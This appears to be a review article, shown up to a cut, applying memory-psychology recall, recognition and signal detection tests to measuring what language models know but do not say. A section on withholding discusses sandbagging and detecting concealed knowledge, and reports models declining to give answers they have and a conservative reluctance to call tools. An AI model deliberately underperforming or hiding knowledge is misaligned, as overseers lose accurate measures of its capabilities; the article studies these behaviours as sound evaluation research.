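# Using recognition and recall tests from memory psychology to find out what language models know but do not say

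## What does it mean to know something and not say it?

Latent knowledge is information that a language model holds but does not show in its ordinary answers. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People often cannot recall a name that is still in their memory, and psychologists have spent about a century comparing ways to test what people still remember. Researchers now try the same tests on language models. When a model gives a wrong answer, they want to know whether it lacks the fact, has it but fails to retrieve it, or has it and withholds it.

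People remember far more than they can retrieve at a given moment (Koriat, 2000). A person may fail to name an acquaintance today but recall the name tomorrow or recognize it in a list. Koriat cites a 1967 experiment in which the psychologist Endel Tulving had people study a list of words and then tested their recall three times in a row. Only about half of the words were recalled all three times.

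### Available but not accessible

The standard terms for this gap come from *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966). A memory is *available* if it is in storage, and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it under the current conditions. Someone who forgets a word may have lost it from storage or may only be unable to retrieve it, and the experiment had to distinguish these two cases.

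Tulving and Pearlstone played tape-recorded word lists to 929 high-school students around Toronto. Each list consisted of category headings, each followed by one, two or four members of the category. For example, "weapons" was followed by *bomb* and *cannon*, and "crimes" by *treason* and *theft*. Each student heard one of nine kinds of list, from 12 to 48 words long, once. Students had to remember the words but not the headings. Half of each class then got a recall booklet containing only numbered blank lines, while the other half got a booklet that listed the headings.

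On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, students who had the category headings recalled about 35 words, and students who didn't recalled about 16. The gap narrowed as the lists got shorter and had more words per category. With four words per category, students recalled 15.1 words with the headings and 13.4 without them on the 24-word list, and the difference on the 12-word list was not statistically significant.

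Both halves of a class heard the same material under the same conditions until they opened the booklets, so on average they must have stored the same words. The headings helped students retrieve more of them. A second test, in which everyone got the headings, supports this. The students who had gone without them the first time now recalled more words on every list except that 12-word list. The students who had the headings both times recalled about as many words as before (21.17 on average, then 21.20), so a second try did not improve recall by itself.

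A student who reads the heading "four-footed animals" might guess *cow* without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how often this would happen from published norms of what people say when they hear a category name. On the 24-word list with the smallest significant gap, students with headings wrote down 3.1 more words, right or wrong, than students without them. Guessing would account for about 0.16 more correct words, but the actual gain was 1.7. On the 48-category list, guessing would account for two or three words at most, out of a gap of nearly 20. So guessing does not explain the result in people, but it is a much more serious worry with language models, which are extremely good at guessing from a hint.

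The headings helped students recall words from categories that they otherwise could not recall at all. Once students had recalled any word from a category, they recalled about as many of its words without the heading as with it, an average of 2.32 in both groups.

### Four ways to ask for a name

According to Psych Web's *Recognition Testing*, most people can recognise the names of their grade-school teachers even when they cannot recall them. A woman who has not thought about her third-grade teacher for forty years, for example, might be unable to recall the name Mrs. Morrison but still recognise it.

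In *free recall*, someone asks a woman who taught her in third grade and gives no hint. In *cued recall*, she gets a hint, such as the first letter of the name or a photograph of the classroom, but she still has to produce the name herself. In *yes/no recognition*, she hears "Was it Mrs. Morrison?" and accepts or rejects the name. In a *forced choice*, she must pick between Morrison, the target, and three distractors, Harper, Delgado and Whitfield. Laboratory versions usually test people on a list they have just studied, so a yes/no question there means "was this word on the list?"

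Scores on yes/no questions depend partly on how readily a person says yes. If one person says yes when she is 70% sure, another only at 90%, and a third to be agreeable, their scores will differ even if they remember equally well. Forced choice avoids this problem because everyone has to pick exactly one option. But guessing among four names succeeds a quarter of the time, and weak distractors make the test far too easy. Psych Web warns teachers that if only the correct options on an exam contain words from the lectures, a student who understood nothing could get about nine out of ten right by picking whatever looks familiar.

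Recognition is usually easier than recall, but the tests can't be strictly ranked with free recall as the hardest, because people sometimes recall words they fail to recognize. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 people learned 48 word pairs until they got through them perfectly twice, then failed to identify about 10% of the learned words in a recognition test. They were better at recalling a pair's second word from the first than at recognizing the second word when they saw it. In later experiments, reported in *Recallable but not recognizable* (Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021), people produced studied words from a cue and immediately labelled some of them as new. A failed recognition test, like a failed recall test, therefore doesn't prove that the memory is gone.

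Recall also requires more information than recognition, which is why Tulving and Pearlstone relied on cues. In a recognition test, the examiner supplies the answer and the person only judges it, so success shows that the person has stored something about the answer, but perhaps not enough to produce it. A student given the cue "weapons" still has to produce the word *cannon*.

### How a language model produces an answer

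A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as a large neural network made up of many small computing units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. If the model cannot search the web and the prompt does not contain the answer, anything it knows must come from those weights.

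The network first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then transforms these vectors step by step. The vectors between input and output are the model's hidden states, and they can carry information that doesn't appear in the output. Anthropic has found patterns inside its model Claude that each correspond to a particular word and can be active while Claude writes something else. Researchers often read hidden states with a probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose.

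At the end the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, u, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the "temperature", a setting that whoever runs the model can change. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of continuing the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. At τ = 1 the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. The program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next one. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of *all* to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so it gives the same output every time.

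A model answers questions by the same process. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a good model gives *Charles* a high probability, and after *Charles* it gives *Darwin* a high probability, because its training text contained many questions followed by their answers. The model assigns the right answer a probability rather than looking the fact up in a table, and that probability can change from high to low when the question is reworded.

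In pretraining, a network learns to predict billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model and gives it most of its factual knowledge. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to train it to produce the one that people (or another model) preferred. A last stage rewards it for solving problems with checkable answers. The textbook's example of a preference pair is two responses to a question about how to embezzle money. One refuses because embezzling is a felony, and the other starts with fake expense reports. Training pushes the model towards the refusal. Preference alignment changes what the model says when someone asks, but isn't aimed at what it learned about expense reports in pretraining.

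### Why one wrong answer is weak evidence of ignorance

If a model gives the right word a probability of 10%, a single attempt will miss it nine times out of ten. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Knowing Without Naming* that ten attempts still miss such a word 35% of the time, and twenty miss it 12% of the time. They settled on 21 attempts per word. Even if all 21 fail, the true probability could still be up to about 14% per attempt.

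Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but can hide the answer to which the model gives the most probability. Suppose the right answer has two common forms, "NYC" and "New York City", with a probability of 0.3 each, and a wrong answer has one form with 0.4. The right city has a total probability of 0.6, but the model outputs the wrong one every time. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give this sort of mismatch as one reason not to judge knowledge by a single generated answer. They also found a more extreme mismatch in 9% of their questions, where a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples.

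Whether a model recalls a fact can also depend on how the question is worded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that may answer correctly that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two explanations in the paper's title, that the model lacks the fact or that it has the fact but fails to recall it. On the paper's set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts when shown the original passage up to the missing words. Without written-out reasoning, the same models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts across differently worded questions.

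Some wrong answers do come from ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three tries. The inconsistency suggests that the model had not stored the date, though a single answer would not have shown this. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing partly to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

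The same work offers a theoretical reason to try recognition tests on models. To produce a valid statement, a model must in effect reject all the invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's rate of invalid output is at least roughly twice the error rate from using its probabilities to sort valid statements from random errors. The result concerns averages, so it cannot show that a model knows any particular answer it failed to give. But given this result, it is not surprising that a model could judge statements more accurately than it produces them.

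### Failing to retrieve and withholding

A model can also withhold an answer that it could give to an ordinary question, because something in its training or instructions steers it to a different response. This differs from a failure to retrieve, in which the fact is available but the question does not bring it out.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The base model, without the later training, stayed at 100%. Anyone who had seen only the 48.1% would have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject. Goel and colleagues present this work as preliminary, but the model's perfect score on the original questions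 leaves little doubt that it had the knowledge.

Cues, recognition questions and a return to the original context suit cases where we suspect a retrieval failure, because they leave the model less to retrieve. They may do nothing if the model is withholding what it knows. The Haiku questions were already forced-choice, so the right answer was among the options.

To detect withholding, researchers borrow tests designed for people who have a motive to hide what they know. Someone who does not know the answers gets about half the questions right on a two-option test, so a score far below half suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. In a model, such a score would be a sign of sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below its ability. Haiku's 62 out of 129 is too close to half to be such a sign. Another borrowed method, the guilty-knowledge test, compares a suspect's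 reactions to the true detail of a crime with reactions to details that would seem just as plausible to an outsider. With a model, researchers can compare hidden states instead of reactions. Cued recall may also help, if giving a model part of a secret it was trained to conceal leads it to reveal the rest.

Some silences fit neither case well. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude declines to answer by default, and that an internal signal for familiar names switches the refusal off. Claude answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but not about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers switched the signal on for Batkin, Claude claimed that he plays chess. The signal can also come on by itself for a name that Claude recognises but knows nothing else about, and Claude then makes something up. A model could conceivably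 make the opposite error and say "I don't know" when it has a fact, could retrieve it and has no reason to hide it, because its threshold for answering is too high. A test for this error has to measure the threshold separately from the knowledge, which is the purpose of signal detection analysis.

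## How can what a model knows be separated from how readily it answers?

Signal detection theory uses yes/no answers to measure separately how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily they say yes. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* that without this separation, researchers may treat patients for poor memory when the patients are only less willing than healthy people to say they recognize a word.

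Researchers can easily make the same mistake with language models. Suppose they show two models the same statements, half true and half false, and ask whether each is true. Model A accepts 84% of the true statements and 50% of the false ones. Model B accepts 50% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones. Both are right 67% of the time, so they look identical by accuracy, but A looks far more knowledgeable if researchers count only the true statements each model accepts.

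Accepting a true statement is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. In a memory experiment, a hit is saying "old" to a studied word, and a false alarm is saying "old" to an unstudied one. The analysis needs only the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F, because the rate of misses (rejecting true statements) is 1 − H and the rate of correct rejections (rejecting false ones) is 1 − F.

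### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each statement gives the model some evidence that the statement is true. In the simplest version, which *Beyond detection rate* explains for beginners, evidence is a position on a line. The evidence for false statements follows a bell curve centred on 0, and the evidence for true statements follows a bell curve of the same width centred further to the right. The curves overlap because some false statements look more plausible than some true ones. The model accepts any statement whose evidence exceeds a threshold, k.

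Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those centres. Both can be calculated from H and F.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(0.84) is about 1, because 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its centre. Likewise z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. The false-alarm rate is the share of the false-statement curve to the right of k, so z(F) = −k. The hit rate is the share of the true-statement curve to the right of k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

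d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Adding them instead gives d′ − 2k. Halving that and reversing the sign gives the distance of the threshold from the midpoint:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For model A, d′ is 1 − 0 = 1 and c is −½(1 + 0) = −0.5. For model B, d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1 and c is −½(0 − 1) = +0.5. The two models tell true from false equally well, but model A answers yes more often because its threshold is low and model B's is high.

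Another model, C, knows more than it seems to. It accepts only 16% of the true statements, but it also accepts just 2.3% of the false ones.

| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Correct overall | d′ | c | Predicted two-option score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 50% | 67% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 76% |
| Model B | 50% | 16% | 67% | 1.0 | +0.5 | 76% |
| Model C | 16% | 2.3% | 57% | 1.0 | +1.5 | 76% |

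Model C has latent knowledge that doesn't show in its answers because its threshold for accepting a statement as true is high. It distinguishes true statements from false ones as well as the other models do, but rejects five out of six true statements. The last column of the table shows the score we should expect if each model had to choose between a true statement and a false one.

### Why forced choice removes the threshold

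Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together, from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. Models A, B and C are three points on the same curve. A model that cannot tell true from false accepts both at the same rate, so its curve is a diagonal line and the area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5. Better discrimination bends the curve towards the top left corner and raises the AUC towards 1.

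Levi and colleagues explain that an examiner can draw this curve by asking for ratings, say from 1 for "surely new" to 6 for "surely old", without asking anyone to change their threshold. Counting only the 6s as yes gives the hit and false-alarm rates of a very strict threshold. Counting the 5s and 6s gives those of a looser one, and so on, for five points in all.

The AUC also equals the score on a forced choice between two options. Suppose a model sees a true statement next to a false one and picks whichever has more evidence. Take a false statement with evidence x. The chance that a random true statement beats it is the share of the true-statement curve to the right of x, which is also the hit rate of a model with its threshold at x. Averaging over all false statements moves x across the whole false-statement curve, and the false-alarm rate runs from 0 to 1 as it does so. The average is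 therefore the area under the ROC curve:

P(correct) = ∫ H dF = AUC

*A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* gives this derivation for the firing of nerve cells. The derivation does not require bell curves. The result goes back to a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets, which *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided* cites for it. Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge using similar comparisons between right and wrong answers.

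If the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, we can calculate the score from d′. The evidence for the true statement minus the independent evidence for the false one has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The model therefore picks the true statement with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position back into a proportion. With d′ = 1, this is Φ(0.71), or about 76%. All three models should get that score, including model C, because a forced choice requires each model to pick a statement.

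The theorem assumes that the chooser has no preference for one position, but language models can have one. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 20 times on the same four-option questions, shuffling the options each time, and found that its accuracy and confidence depended on the order. Averaging over many orders reduces this problem.

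With four options the right answer must beat three distractors instead of one:

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)³ dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. For d′ = 1 the formula gives about 55%, so scores of 55% on a four-option test and 76% on a two-option test can reflect the same knowledge. The conversion assumes that the three distractors are equally tempting, which they often aren't. Kumaran and colleagues used a question about who received a particular engineering award in 2010, and one of its four options is "Golden Gate". A model that rules this option out is choosing among three, so the formula overestimates its d′.

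### When one curve is wider than the other

A single pair of rates cannot test the assumption that the curves are equally wide, because calculating d′ and c takes both rates. With several pairs, researchers can plot z(H) against z(F). If both curves are bell-shaped, the points fall on a straight line whose slope, s, is the standard deviation of the evidence for unstudied items divided by that for studied ones. In human recognition memory the slope averages about 0.8, according to Levi and colleagues, so the curve for studied words is about 25% wider than the curve for unstudied ones.

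One proposed reason that studied words vary more in memory strength than new words is that people learn some words on a list better than others. Spanton and Berry (2020), in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, wrote that nobody had yet verified a psychological explanation. Other psychologists prefer models in which a graded feeling of familiarity combines with all-or-none recollection.

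When the slope isn't 1, d′ changes with the threshold. Take a person with a slope of 0.8 who has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, so that d′ = 1. If she becomes stricter and her false-alarm rate falls to 16%, her hit rate falls to 58% and her d′ rises to 1.2. If she becomes more lenient and her false-alarm rate rises to 84%, her d′ drops to 0.8. Her memory is the same throughout. A measure called d_a corrects for this by taking the slope into account:

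d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

It gives about 1.10 at all three of her thresholds. With s = 1 it is the same as d′.

Levi and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments in which two groups had the same sensitivity but different criteria. A sound measure should show a false difference in about 5% of them. The corrected hit rate (H − F), d′ and even the AUC (estimated by joining the points with straight lines) often exceeded that rate, while d_a did well. In earlier simulations by Rotello and colleagues, false differences became more common with more data, reaching 100% in some cases. This is a worry for work on language models, where a researcher can easily collect 100,000 answers and get a tiny margin of error around a biased estimate.

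### What counts as a signal when a model answers a question?

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applied the full theory to language models in a study with preregistered hypotheses. The models were small: Meta's Llama-3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, and the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, which makes 168,000 answers. A program marked them right or wrong. As the evidence behind each answer, Cacioli took its average log-probability:

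(1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

L is the number of tokens in the answer. The value is high when the model assigned a high probability to every successive token. Right answers were the signal and wrong answers the noise, so a hit was a right answer with a log-probability above the threshold, and a false alarm was a wrong answer above it.

Cacioli's study measured whether a model's confidence reveals its errors. The models supplied the items themselves, and the analysis compared their right answers with their wrong ones. This is quite different from a recognition test, where the experimenter decides which words are old and which are new, and shows the person both.

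Suppose a model has a fact, fails to retrieve it and gives a wrong answer with low confidence. The analysis counts that answer as noise that stayed below the threshold, so sensitivity goes up, and the data don't show that the model has the fact. In a July follow-up, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli pointed out that open questions include no trials without a signal and require no yes/no decision. This also makes the criterion hard to interpret, because a model that answers every question is not deciding whether to answer.

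In human experiments, paying people more for hits or fining them for false alarms shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity. Cacioli's main hypothesis was that changing the temperature would do the same to a model. Instead, both changed between the lowest temperature (0.1) and the highest (2.0). Sensitivity, measured by AUC, rose by 0.07 to 0.15, and the criterion moved from about −2.9 to about −1.4.

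The models did not become more knowledgeable as the temperature and AUC rose. On one set of questions, the base model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34% over the same temperature range. Changing the temperature changes the model's answers, whereas changing the payment in a recognition test leaves the word on the screen the same. One plausible reason the AUC rose is that high temperatures produce many wrong answers made of unlikely words, which are easy to tell from the right ones.

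#### Two tests that should not be expected to agree

Cacioli also gave the models 2,000 of the questions in four-option form. The prediction was that forced choice and confidence would yield similar sensitivities, but the sensitivities differed.

| Model | Correct with four options | d′ from forced choice | d_a from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 80.4% | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 94.5% | 2.85 | 1.97 |
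| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 97.5% | 3.31 | 1.39 |

Cacioli attributes the failure mainly to the test being too easy. When a model gets 97.5% right, getting a few more questions right or wrong changes d′ a lot. But harder distractors might not have made the two estimates agree, because the area theorem links a yes/no test to a forced choice only when both compare the same two sets of items. Here the forced choice compared the right answer to a question with wrong answers to the same question, while the confidence analysis compared answers across different questions. It is therefore not contradictory that the instruction-tuned Llama scored highest on the forced choice and lowest on the confidence analysis.

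In another analysis in the study, closer to a recognition test, Cacioli compared the probabilities each model assigned to the correct answer and to its own wrong answer. Sensitivity (d_a) was about zero, and in most conditions the correct answer was less probable than the wrong one. With randomly chosen wrong answers instead, d_a for the same correct answers was between 1.7 and 3.4.

Neither figure fairly measures what the models knew. A model's own wrong answer is about the hardest distractor possible, because the model just gave it a high enough probability to generate it, while a random wrong answer is among the easiest. Average log-probability is also higher for fluent text, so a correct answer in a phrasing the model would not use scores low even if the model knows the fact.

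#### A correction

The March study reported slopes between 0.52 and 0.84, so the evidence for right answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones. Cacioli suggested this is because the models store some facts firmly and others barely, an explanation psychologists have also proposed for people. But in July Cacioli reported quite different slopes, from 0.78 to 1.18, for the same three models and Google's Gemma-2.

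Part of the change came from fixing the scoring program, which had marked many right answers wrong when they came inside a longer sentence. It had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of a less wordy model's, although Cacioli had argued in March that such misses would affect all conditions alike and leave comparisons intact. After the fix, Mistral's accuracy on trivia rose from 43% to 56%.

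Scoring does not explain everything, however, because the base model's slope was 0.78 in March and 1.18 in July even with the old scores. Cacioli had changed how the analysis divides the confidence scale into bins, which seems the most likely cause. A slope that depends this much on the bins is weak evidence about how a model stores facts.

The temperature result also changed. With the corrected scores and a new measure of how informative the confidence was, three of the four models barely changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, while the base model's confidence became clearly more informative. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama still have similar sensitivity after the correction (d_a of 1.47 and 1.35), which fits the idea that instruction tuning mostly changes how a model responds rather than how well its confidence tracks the truth.

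### A test with a fixed zero

Measuring a criterion properly requires a model to make real yes/no decisions, on some questions where yes is right and some where no is right. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for decisions about when to act. It starts with a case much like models A and B. On a benchmark that tests when to use a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't.

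Dong and colleagues then built 1,880 questions about physical situations. One asks whether using a humidifier in a very dry room is a wise choice. The other three in its group ask about an industrial dehumidifier in the same room and about each machine in a dangerously wet one. All four require the same knowledge of what the machines do, and whether a given machine is a good idea depends only on the state of the room.

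Each question gets an evidence score, E, which is the room's distance from normal before the action minus its distance afterwards. The very dry room is at −2 on a scale of moisture, and the humidifier adds two steps, so the room returns to 0 and the score is +2. The dehumidifier removes three, which takes the room to −5 and gives a score of −3. Yes is correct whenever E is above zero. The researchers then fitted a curve to how often each model says yes:

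P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(E − t)])

The slope a is the model's sensitivity, and its criterion is t, the score at which it would say yes half the time. On an ordinary benchmark, the usual measure of criterion, c, depends on the mix of examples. Here, a score of zero means the same thing for every model.

They tested 44 open models. Within a model family, sensitivity generally rose with size. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Of the 21 models whose criterion could be measured when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, 18 were conservative, meaning that they said yes less often than they should. Size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

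Some of this reluctance is only a bias toward answering "no". Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model that is reluctant to act should then answer "yes" more often, while a model biased toward "no" will keep answering "no". For four of the 16 models tested this way, the bias explained nearly all of the apparent caution. The other twelve stayed conservative. True/false tests of a model's knowledge should probably also ask each question both ways.

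The fitted criterion, t, has two weaknesses. In nine of the 21 models, the rate of saying yes does not reach one half at any score, so t is extrapolated beyond the data. A model's criterion on these questions is also a poor guide to its criterion elsewhere. The correlation with c on the tool-calling benchmark was −0.01, so one test is not enough to call a model cautious in general.

### Changing the criterion without changing the knowledge

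If sensitivity and criterion are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues first tried steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. They found the vector by training a probe to detect when the model was about to say yes. Steering raised the share of examples on which Mistral-24B called a tool from 37% to 55% and moved its criterion, c, from +0.39 to −0.13, while its accuracy fell by three points. But they chose the steering strength from settings that kept sensitivity, d′, within 25% of its original value, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged.

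Their next experiment is more convincing. They trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, so that the shift became part of the weights, and tested them on questions they had not trained on. All four became more ready to act, and none showed a significant change in sensitivity. The AUC changed by less than 0.02 on five other benchmarks. Accuracy on the new questions rose by one to five points, because all four models had started out too cautious. Training on the correct answers instead raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points and also raised sensitivity.

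A prompt or a round of fine-tuning that gets more right answers out of a model may only have lowered its threshold for answering. Someone looking for latent knowledge may want this, because the model has started to give right answers that it could already distinguish from wrong ones. But it will also accept more wrong answers, and the only way to tell how many is to measure its false-alarm rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts.

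Prompts are a less precise tool. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium three two-choice tasks and warned them that one answer carried a high risk. The models mostly shifted away from the risky answer. In all three tasks, GPT-5's criterion was below −0.6 with one warning and above +0.6 with the opposite warning. Its sensitivity sometimes changed too, in one case by 41%. In Cacioli's March study, a prompt to be cautious made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of questions and slightly reduced their sensitivity.

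Kumaran and colleagues studied how confident a model must be before it answers. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 four-option questions and recorded each model's confidence in the option it chose. Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option, declining to answer, and told the models to choose it if no answer was clearly correct. Confidence in the first round predicted whether a model would decline in the second far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. The researchers could estimate the confidence level at which each model was equally likely to answer or decline. Every question had a correct option, so a model that declined a question it had earlier answered correctly was withholding a right answer.

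They also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They took 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions that Gemma had answered correctly, and computed the average difference between its hidden states in the two groups. Adding this vector made Gemma decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more. Most of the effect came from a change in confidence rather than a change in how Gemma acted on it. Hits and false alarms alone could not have distinguished these two changes, because raising all the evidence by some amount affects them in the same way as lowering the threshold by that amount.

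### How much of its knowledge does a model's confidence use?

People often sense that they know a word before they can produce it, which psychologists call a feeling of knowing. A model's confidence might likewise contain information that its answers don't. To test this, researchers need to compare the model's confidence with the knowledge it uses to answer, because a model that knows more will also be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

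Meta-d′ is the standard measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model makes a series of two-way judgements, from which its d′ is calculated, and rates its confidence in each. An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence as its judgement, and would be more confident the further that evidence was from the threshold. For such an observer, d′ determines how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that the ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings.

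The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the evidence behind the judgement, and a lower ratio means that some of that evidence is lost. A ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on something the judgement did not use, which would be the most interesting case for latent knowledge.

Servajean and Servajean found M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90, all below 1. Their models classified sentences by whether they were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from them, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The more common measure, the AUC of confidence for right against wrong answers, mostly followed how well the models did on the tasks (its rank correlation with d′ was 0.9). In one comparison, Mistral on the speech-or-writing task had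 a higher M-ratio but a lower AUC than DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative task.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, reported a similar range for six other models, from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. These figures are harder to trust because Dai and Wang computed both d′ and meta-d′ from the same confidence ratings. Their test included four-option questions and open maths problems, which have no two-way judgement from which to compute d′, so they computed it by counting how often confidence in right and wrong answers exceeded a threshold. Cacioli used a similar method in an earlier version of the July paper but dropped it because, when both numbers come from one table, their ratio stays close to 1 and mostly reflects the widths of the two curves.

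Dai and Wang's simpler finding, which is solid, is that models use only a few numbers when asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up at least 78% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. Ratings that are nearly always the same give very few points on an ROC curve. Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which did better on their measure for every model.

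For open questions, Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory: the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that is removed by knowing the model's confidence. Across the four models, this share on trivia ranged from 15% for Gemma-2 to 30% for the base version of Llama. That is enough to be useful for selecting answers. If each model kept only the half of its answers with the highest log-probability, accuracy would rise from 48% to 74% for the base Llama and from 63% to 80% for Gemma-2.

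Another measure of confidence is P(True). The researcher shows a model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and records the probability the model gives to the word "True". Kadavath and colleagues used it in 2022, and Cacioli credits their work with establishing that models can distinguish the questions they answer correctly from the ones they don't. Kumaran and colleagues used a related method, in which they showed each model its own answer and had it choose one of ten levels of certainty. These ratings were worse than the answer's probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict when the models would decline to answer, so they contained information that the probability did not.

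P(True) is better than log-probability for finding latent knowledge. It always measures the probability of the same word, so it doesn't directly penalize an answer for being long or oddly phrased. Researchers can also test a right answer that the model has never produced alongside wrong ones, and so measure both hits and false alarms. The wrong answers are necessary because a model that gives "True" a probability of 0.8 for every proposed answer has a low criterion and a d′ of zero.

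## Can models recognise answers they cannot produce?

Language models can learn to recognise a fact before they can state it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models a set of invented facts, and the models could confirm the facts before they could answer plain questions about them. But a model can pick the right answer from a list without knowing it, so a good recognition score is evidence of latent knowledge only if the researcher has ruled out easier ways to get that score.

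### How to give a model a forced-choice test

A forced-choice test needs distractors of the same kind as the right answer. As Davidson and colleagues point out, it is much easier to reject *Banana* as the capital of France than to reject *London*. If the answer is a number, the researcher can make a distractor by shifting it slightly. Davidson and colleagues changed the true closing values of the S&P 500 share index by up to 2%.

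Models often choose an option because of its place in the list, so the researcher repeats each question with the options in different orders and averages the results. Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, but a shorter version of the test uses only four, with the right answer in a different place each time.

A researcher with access to the model's output probabilities can read the probability of each letter instead of relying on the letter it writes. A model that gives A 0.41 and B 0.40 writes the same letter as one that gives A 0.95, but the probabilities show how close B came. The probabilities also let the researcher correct for a preference for particular letters. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran their test on 30 books that could not have been in the model's training data, so all four letters should have had about the same average probability. They measured how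 far the averages were from equal and adjusted the model's later answers accordingly.

Another method shows the model only the question and compares the probabilities of the options' full texts, which penalises long or oddly phrased options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) checked how well this method agreed with grading a model's free answers to maths problems. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, this method scored 0.07 and ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26.

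The score then needs a correction for guessing. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among n options on the rest. Its score, p, will be k + (1 − k)/n, which gives:

k = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

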